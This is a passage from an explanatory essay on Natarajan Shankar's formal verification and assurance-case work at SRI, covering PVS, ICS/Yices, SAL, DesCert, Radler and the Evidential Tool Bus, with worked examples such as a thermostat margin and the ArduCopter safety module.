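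Shankar prefers the approach of the logician Hao Wang, who studied particular classes of problem and looked for the fastest way to settle each. Few interesting theorems fall entirely within a class that an algorithm can decide, but many of their subproblems do. A prover should therefore use search, heuristics or human guidance to break a problem down, then pass the pieces to specialized procedures.

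The paper also touches on an older dispute over whether provers should imitate people. The Logic Theorist, a pioneering 1950s program, used human-like heuristics, and Wang showed that simple decision procedures could prove the same theorems. Shankar thinks human-like heuristics have not turned out to be the key to theorem proving, but he calls the dispute "beside the point". For him, the important distinction is between uniform methods and methods fitted to the problem.

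AI systems now write proofs that provers such as Lean check, and Helwer's assessment of the progress in 2026 suggests that this is becoming affordable for ordinary software teams. These results count against Shankar's pessimism about general methods, since a language model is a very general method, but they count less against his reasons for it. He was criticizing a fixed search procedure that ignores the subject of the theorem, whereas a trained model can use what it has learned about that subject. Specialized procedures also remain useful to the model. In Lean, it can call one for linear arithmetic instead of writing out the routine steps.

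Shankar lists several unsolved problems with his own approach. Specialized procedures are hard to reuse, because a prover needs more from them than "proved" or "not proved", and they may contain errors. In *The Mechanical Verification of a DPLL-Based Satisfiability Solver*, Shankar and Vaucher (2011) addressed the risk of errors by using PVS to verify a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. They wanted it to be part of a small verified program that would check the results of faster, unverified ones.

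### From ICS to Yices

In 2001, Jean-Christophe Filliâtre, Owre, Rueß and Shankar described ICS, the Integrated Canonizer and Solver. It directly implemented the corrected version of Shostak's method and let other programs use SRI's decision procedures without running PVS. De Moura, Owre, Rueß, Rushby and Shankar published a later paper on ICS in 2004.

Shostak's method handles only lists of facts that must all hold, so formulas containing "or" need an additional method, such as a SAT solver. Suppose that *x* = 5 and that either *x* < 3 or *x* > 7. The SAT solver first treats the three comparisons as unrelated statements and proposes that *x* = 5 and *x* < 3 are both true. The arithmetic procedure rejects this pair, and the SAT solver records that they cannot hold together. It then tries *x* = 5 with *x* > 7, which the arithmetic procedure also rejects. No options remain, so the formula cannot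 be satisfied. This exchange is the basis of many SMT solvers. De Moura, Rueß and Maria Sorea published SRI's version of it in 2002, and ICS adopted it.

Rushby dates the first version of Yices to 2005, Yices 1 to 2006 and the solver's integration with PVS to 2008. Dutertre and de Moura wrote the 2006 paper that introduced the solver. Shankar's documented contribution is therefore to ICS and the theory behind it, and Yices is mainly his colleagues' work. The 2021 CAV Award for SMT solving did not include him, which is consistent with this division of credit.

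By 2008, SMT solvers routinely handled problems with tens of thousands of variables and constraints. Rushby thought they fit awkwardly with interactive provers, because nobody can work by hand with formulas that large. In PVS they were useful mainly for finishing proofs. He thought model checking was a more natural use for them.

### SAL

Credit for SAL is harder to divide than credit for Yices, because Shankar's co-authors on the 2004 paper about SAL's second version included Owre, Rushby, Rueß and de Moura.

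SAL's model checkers take a description of a system's states and the possible steps between them. The symbolic model checker represents sets of states as compact formulas and can cover every state of a finite system. The bounded model checker uses a SAT solver to check whether the system can reach a bad state within a given number of steps. A third uses an SMT solver to do the same for systems with infinitely many states, such as those with unbounded numbers or continuous time.

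A bounded search cannot by itself show that a system is always safe, but SAL can extend it to a proof by *k*-induction. The car park proof assumed its claim for one state, whereas *k*-induction assumes it for *k* consecutive states, which gives the solver more assumptions to use in proving the claim for the next state.

Rushby illustrates the gain with biphase mark, a protocol for sending data between devices whose clocks differ. One earlier verification, which used PVS with another tool, needed 37 invariants (properties that hold in every reachable state), 4,000 proof steps and hours of computing. In 2006 Geoffrey Brown and Lee Pike verified the protocol in SAL with three trivial lemmas and one large one, and the prover ran for under five seconds. Brown and Pike still had to find the large lemma themselves, and Rushby concluded that finding invariants had replaced deduction as the hard part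 of verification.

### PVS and SAL on one protocol

A failed proof in PVS does not show whether the theorem is false or the user has missed an argument. In *Model Checking Failed Conjectures in Theorem Proving* (2004), Pike, Miner and Torres-Pomales used SAL to find out which. They were working at NASA's Langley Research Center on ROBUS, a communications system designed to keep working when some of its parts fail. Shankar was not an author, so the study is evidence about the tools, not his own verification work.

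In the ROBUS protocol, one unit sends a message to several relays, which pass it on to the receiving units. Each receiver takes a majority vote among the relays it trusts. All working receivers must end up with the same message, even if a faulty sender or relay sends different messages to different units.

Pike and colleagues proved every case of this claim in PVS except one. They translated that case into SAL, whose symbolic model checker found a counterexample in about 16 seconds. With three relays, the failure goes as follows:

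- The faulty sender gives message *v* to relays 1 and 2 but *u* to relay 3.
- Relay 1, also faulty, passes *v* to the first receiver and *u* to the second. The other two relays pass on what they received.
- The first receiver gets *v*, *v* and *u*, and chooses *v*. The second gets *u*, *v* and *u*, and chooses *u*.

The protocol was supposed to tolerate this combination of faults. In an earlier version, relays ignored senders they did not trust. The designers introduced the error when they relaxed that rule to let a unit rejoin the system after a temporary fault. The repair made a relay report an error whenever it had evidence against the sender, unless the whole system had already agreed that the sender was faulty. The team then completed the general proof in PVS.

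An engineer on the team had already spotted this bug, and the study tested whether the tools could find a subtle error that ordinary testing would probably miss. It also showed that a model checker's result can be misleading. An early version of the SAL formula left out a quantifier, which changed its meaning, and SAL reported no counterexample. The team might have believed that result if they hadn't known about the bug.

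### PVS at NASA and its learning curve

NASA still develops PVS libraries for aviation and other safety-critical work. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) describes Plaidypvs, a PVS extension for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. In its running example, the goal is to prove that an aircraft that turns along a circle and then flies straight never leaves that path. KeYmaera X, an existing prover for differential dynamic logic, assumes the logic's axioms, while Plaidypvs includes PVS proofs of them. Users can also reason about an unknown number of aircraft at once. Plaidypvs is part of NASA's PVS library, which held more than 38,000 proved lemmas in 2024.

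Masci and Muñoz (2019), in *An Integrated Development Environment for the Prototype Verification System*, estimate that users usually need several weeks to become fluent in PVS. They blame much of this on the standard interface, which runs inside the text editor Emacs, has more than 100 commands and offers little help with searching the libraries. Their alternative, VSCode-PVS, works in an editor that many programmers already use and adds features such as automatic completion and error messages as the user types. It makes PVS easier to operate, but users still have to learn to state claims precisely and find proofs of them.

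## Assurance cases for software and autonomous vehicles

PVS can prove that a design has a stated property. Someone deciding whether an aircraft may fly also needs reasons to believe that the design matches the machine, that the sensors work and that the property is the right one. An assurance case organizes those reasons by breaking a main claim, such as "this pump will not deliver an overdose", into smaller claims and supporting them with evidence such as proofs, test results and measurements. In some steps the smaller claims logically imply the larger one, while other steps generalize from tests or calculate a probability of failure, as Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) explain in *DesCert*. Engineers usually call an assurance case a safety case if its main claim is about safety.

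### The Nimrod safety case

In *Software Assurance*, Shankar and Bhatt use the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod to show how a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, 90 seconds after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed part of a duct that carried air at 470 °C. The manufacturer, BAE, had added air-to-air refuelling in 1982 and produced the safety case between 2001 and 2004, in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ.

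Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss.

Shankar draws the design lesson that the safety case should have relied on a simple requirement, that fuel and sources of ignition never meet outside the combustion chamber. An inspector could have checked this by looking at where the hot ducts and fuel tanks were, and one duct was dangerously close to a tank. But this lesson covers only part of what Haddon-Cave found. A clear requirement helps a reviewer who is looking for flaws, and by his account the people responsible for the Nimrod were not looking for them.

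### Efficient arguments

Shankar calls an assurance argument efficient if a sceptical reviewer can easily find its flaws by examining the steps one at a time, without testing the whole system. This requires precise claims, checkable assumptions, and reusable tools.

When two programs share a computer and must not interfere with each other, engineers could analyse every memory access in both, but they would have to repeat the work for every new program. They could instead run both on a separation kernel, a small piece of system software that keeps programs apart, and verify the kernel once. That may take more work at first, but every later project can reuse the result. The claim about the kernel is also easier to refute, because a failure in any system that uses the kernel would count against the claim. Shankar's slides call such arguments "fail-big, fail-easy".

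The idea resembles his reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in which he valued formal proofs for exposing doubts. But wide use does not guarantee that anyone will notice an error, as the long-overlooked flaw in Shostak's method showed. That flaw mostly wasted users' time, but an error that let a shared tool accept false claims would undermine every assurance case that relied on the tool.

The savings are also unproven. Shankar and colleagues write that they can measure efficiency only once they have enough data on certification costs.

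### The eight-variables model

Shankar's model of a controlled physical system has eight variables, four of which come from earlier work by the software engineer David Parnas. Shankar (2014), in *Assurance-Driven Design of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates it with a heated room:

| Variable | Meaning | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, *e* | Outside influences | Heat leaking out |
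| Pose, *p* | State of the physical system | Room temperature |
| Monitored, *m* | Quantity the sensor measures | Temperature at the thermometer |
| Input, *i* | Data from the sensor | Temperature reading |
| Command, *k* | Operator's instruction | Set temperature, on or off |
| Output, *o* | Software's signal to the actuator | Heater on or off |
| Controlled, *c* | Actuator's physical effect | Heat from the heater |
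| Display, *d* | Information for the operator | Temperature shown |

The main claim of the assurance case then has this form, where ∧ means "and" and ⟹ means "implies":

World(*e*) ∧ Plant(*e*, *c*, *p*, *m*) ∧ Sensor(*m*, *i*) ∧ Actuator(*o*, *c*) ∧ Controller(*i*, *k*, *o*, *d*) ∧ Operator(*d*, *k*) ⟹ Requirement(*k*, *e*, *p*, *d*)

Only the Controller condition describes the software. The others are assumptions about the world, the physical system (the "plant"), the devices and the operator. If one is false, correct software may still fail. In the car park example, the sensor that missed a motorcycle violated the Sensor assumption.

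In the 2022 version of the room example, the requirement is to keep the temperature between Low and High. The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading falls below Low + Δ and off when it rises above High − Δ, where Δ is a safety margin. The argument assumes that:

- the reading is within ε degrees of the true temperature;
- the temperature changes by at most ρ degrees per second, and always rises while the heater is on;
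- the heater responds within τ seconds of the reading crossing a threshold.

In the worst case the thermometer reads ε degrees too high, so the true temperature is Low + Δ − ε when the reading reaches the threshold. The temperature can fall by another ρτ before the heater responds. It therefore stays at or above Low if Δ ≥ ε + ρτ. The same margin works at the upper limit.

For example, suppose the limits are 18 and 22 degrees, the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, the temperature changes by at most 0.01 degrees per second and the delay is at most 0.7 seconds. The margin must be at least 0.507 degrees, so 0.6 is enough. The heater comes on at a reading of 18.6, when the true temperature may be as low as 18.1, and the temperature can fall by at most another 0.007 degrees during the delay. With these numbers, at least three minutes pass between turning the heater on and off, which protects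 it from wear. The guarantee applies only once the room has reached the permitted range, because the heater cannot cool a room that starts too hot.

Shankar and colleagues print a different condition, (Low + Δ − ε)/ρ < τ. This must be a mistake, because a longer delay would make the condition easier to satisfy. The argument defines every quantity, so a reader can find the mistake by checking one step.

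### What Radler guarantees

The delay τ depends partly on how the software's components communicate. Radler, an SRI framework for building such systems, limits that delay. Shankar developed its theory in papers with Robin Larrieu in 2014 and with Wenchao Li and Léonard Gérard in 2015. A Radler system consists of nodes, which are programs that run at nearly regular intervals. Each time a node runs, it reads its mailboxes, computes a result and sends messages to other nodes.

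Suppose the thermometer takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, a message takes just under 0.1 seconds to arrive, and the thermostat runs every 0.5 seconds. If the temperature crosses the threshold just after a reading, up to 0.1 seconds pass before the next reading, another 0.1 while the message travels, and 0.5 before the thermostat runs, which gives the total of 0.7 seconds.

Shankar and colleagues used PVS to prove general theorems about such systems. For this example, the theorems imply that:

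- readings arrive in order, because the thermometer waits longer between messages than any message takes to arrive;
- the thermostat can conclude that the thermometer has failed if a full half-second period passes without a new reading;
- the newest reading available is never more than 0.2 seconds old;
- if the mailbox holds one message and new messages overwrite old ones, the thermostat misses at most five readings in a row.

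Missing five temperature readings is harmless because the sixth replaces them. But an alarm sent only once might never arrive, so a node has to put it in six consecutive messages.

The theorems apply only if the real computer and network keep to the stated times. Radler generates the code for scheduling and communication, and adds monitors that flag late or missing messages.

### From requirements to evidence in DesCert

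DesCert, short for Design for Certification, combines these ideas with tools from SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it under ARCOS, a programme to make software certification faster. DesCert produces the evidence for certification during the design. The avionics standard DO-178C alone has about 71 objectives, and developers often gather the evidence for them after finishing the software. By then they tend to look for confirmation that the software is safe, and any gaps they find may be too expensive to fix.

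Engineers first write requirements in CLEAR, Honeywell's restricted form of English. One requirement for a microwave oven might be that the magnetron is on whenever the oven is cooking, and another that it is off whenever the door is open. These conflict if someone opens the door during cooking. The Text2Test tool uses an SMT solver to detect such conflicts. It also looks for situations that no requirement covers, generates tests, and translates the requirements into a model for Sally, an SRI model checker.

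The engineers then divide the software into Radler nodes and write a contract for each, stating what the node may assume and must deliver. Other tools, many of them from Michael Ernst's group at the University of Washington, check the code. One, the Checker Framework, can stop a program from passing unchecked user input to a database. RACK, a database built by GE Research, stores the evidence and records which tool produced it and from which files.

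### The ArduCopter test

The team tried DesCert on Advanced Fail Safe, a safety module for ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones. In the test scenario, a simulated drone flies a surveillance route without a pilot. The module runs on a separate computer and takes over if the battery runs low, if the GPS signal or the link to the ground is lost for three seconds, or if the drone breaks a limit on altitude, distance or area. Depending on the problem, it makes the drone hover, correct its position, fly to a safe point, return or land.

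Engineers themselves found gaps in the original plan while formalizing it as precise requirements. The drone was supposed to return to its launch site when the battery ran low, but it needed GPS to find the way. The plan did not cover a low battery and a loss of GPS together, so the team added a rule to land immediately. The plan also gave the three boundary limits equal priority, so it did not specify how the drone should respond if it broke two at once. The team ranked altitude first, then area, then distance. These gaps are the test's most persuasive results, because testing each failure separately could easily miss them.

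The automated checks found less:

| What the team checked | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between requirements | Text2Test, Z3 | None found |
| Gaps in each set of requirements | Text2Test, Z3 | Gaps reported |
| Four properties of the requirements | Sally | Verified |
| Test generation for the battery requirements | Text2Test, HiLiTE | 64.6% coverage |
| Message order, loss and age | PVS | Proved for Radler designs in general |

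In one reported gap, the battery requirements specified no command for a drone with working GPS and a well-charged battery. Shankar and colleagues explain that this is normal flight, which another set of requirements covers. Their explanation is plausible, but the tool had not analysed the sets together, so the result does not show that the full requirements are complete.

Three of the four properties checked with Sally require the module to leave its normal state, one when the battery is low, one after too many GPS losses and one after too many communication losses. The fourth concerns instructions from the ground station, and none covers the boundary limits. The first three are weak. For example, a module that reacted to a low battery by hovering until the drone fell would satisfy the battery property.

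Shankar and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They had not certified the translation from CLEAR to Sally, so the model might differ from the requirements. They had applied their code analysis tools only to isolated examples. Only HiLiTE, Honeywell's test generator, had gone through formal qualification, the process by which a certification authority accepts a tool's results. They considered qualifying the others too expensive for a research project. Efficient arguments depend on trusted tools, so much of the work remained to be done. The team also limited its evidence to the module and did not certify the autopilot or the drone.

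The team later applied DesCert to a defence avionics platform, according to *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (Bhatt, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract that lists Shankar as an author. The abstract reports no results for that platform.

### The Evidential Tool Bus

When a file changes, someone has to work out which evidence is out of date. The Evidential Tool Bus, or ETB, automates this. Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues (2014), a group that included Owre and Shankar, describe its language in *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus*. Datalog is a simple language for drawing conclusions from facts and rules. Given a list of parents, for example, two rules are enough to work out everyone's ancestors. In ETB, a rule can also run another program. Shankar, in *Composing High-Assurance Software with the Evidential Tool Bus*, gives this example:

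`sat(F, M) :- yices(F, S, M), equal(S, 'sat').`

The symbol `:-` means "if". To show that formula F has the solution M, ETB runs Yices on F and checks that the answer is "sat". Further rules list every solution. If F describes a whole number from 1 to 3, Yices might first find 1. ETB then excludes 1 and runs Yices again, repeating this with each new solution until none remain. It ends with all three numbers and a record of four Yices runs.

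That record, or derivation, serves as the argument of an assurance case. Its conclusion is the main claim, the rules are the steps and the tools' outputs are the evidence. Shankar's 2014 slides apply this to DO-178C. Under one rule, software is compliant if it passes six groups of checks, and further rules break these down into tool runs and reviews. The version-control system Git identifies the exact version of each file. A derivation shows that the conditions of every rule held, but people still have to judge whether the rules are adequate and the tools reliable.

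*Continuous Safety & Security Evidence Generation, Curation and Assurance Case Construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024), presented at an avionics conference, demonstrates the second version of ETB in an industrial aviation workflow, where it connects DesCert, RACK and tools that build assurance cases. The demonstration shows that these tools can work together, but it is not an independent evaluation because ETB's developers took part.

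*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies ETB to a car that parks itself. The team worked at fortiss, which develops ETB with SRI, and at the car-parts maker DENSO. Shankar was not an author, though two members of the team also worked on the avionics paper. A driver leaves the car in a drop-off zone, and the software plans a route to a free space. The main safety requirement is that the car never hits a pedestrian while moving. The car detects objects with a machine-learning model that developers retrain as they collect more data.

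The team wrote its argument as Datalog rules, with separate goals for the requirements, the components and the whole system. If the requirements change, ETB always reruns the goals that use them directly. It reruns later goals only if those reruns produce different files. This avoids rebuilding the whole case after every change.

Sorokin and colleagues connected one testing tool, OpenSBT, which searches a simulator for dangerous situations. They left a complete assurance case for later work. Users still had to write and check the rules by hand, which the team found manageable only for simple cases. The study did not assess how likely OpenSBT was to have missed a dangerous situation. OpenSBT supplied a set of critical scenarios as evidence, and someone still had to decide whether a car with those problems was safe enough.

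### Shankar's statements on AI and autonomy

Shankar does not appear to have published a view on AI risk or AI-written code, including in 2025 and 2026. The closest is the joint abstract on DesCert, which Varadarajan (2024) of Honeywell presented on 6 May 2024. According to the abstract, DesCert supports the "effective and safe use of generative AI" in writing requirements. The team had built a prototype in which a model drafts requirements in CLEAR, engineers review them one by one, and the tools check for conflicts, gaps and violations of stated properties. Engineers still have to notice when a draft omits a hazard that nobody has written down.

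In 2025 slides, Shankar's laboratory at SRI warned that code and attacks from current language models will probably make software security worse. The formal methods group's May 2025 slides list CoProver, which uses a language model to assist interactive proving, but do not name its developers. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis (SyGuS) with LLM and Predicate Sub-Typing*, by Shankar's colleague Graham-Lengrand, proposes using formal methods to steer a model towards provably correct code. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby wrote the 2024 report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* without Shankar as a co-author.

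DARPA has also funded Shankar's work on vehicles. His 2014 slides describe an assurance case for a robot called Landshark and plans to adapt the approach to a car. In December 2022 he spoke at a DARPA event about a "Software Development and Assurance Pipeline". ARCOS concerns certification, and there is no clear record that he took part in a DARPA programme devoted to autonomy.

### Components without a precise specification

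In the eight-variables model, the parking car's object detector belongs under the Sensor assumption. For a thermometer, that assumption is a simple inequality, which an engineer can check against a better thermometer. For the detector, the assumption would be that it reports every pedestrian in the car's path. People understand this claim, but nobody can define precisely which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so a theorem prover has no formula to work with. In 2026, the agenda of an NII Shonan Meeting on AI in physical systems still included ways of inferring specifications.

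Sorokin and colleagues replace the missing proof with goals for the detector's training data, model, verification and monitoring while the car is in use. The formula still holds, but one of its assumptions now depends on samples and tests. A reviewer can refute the claim by finding one pedestrian that the detector missed, but cannot tell from the argument how many others it would miss. Reuse is also harder, because evidence about one version of the detector may not apply after retraining. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for a system's design, operation and later updates. ETB can rerun the tests after each update, but it cannot determine whether they are sufficient.

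Bloomfield and Rushby favour another option, which is to put a simpler safety module in charge of a learned component. ArduCopter's module could work this way, because battery level, GPS loss and a missing ground signal are clearly defined however the autopilot chooses its route. The parking car is harder to protect because its emergency brake works only if the learned detector recognizes an obstacle. A separate distance sensor could stop the car for any object without recognizing a pedestrian, but it would also stop for harmless objects.
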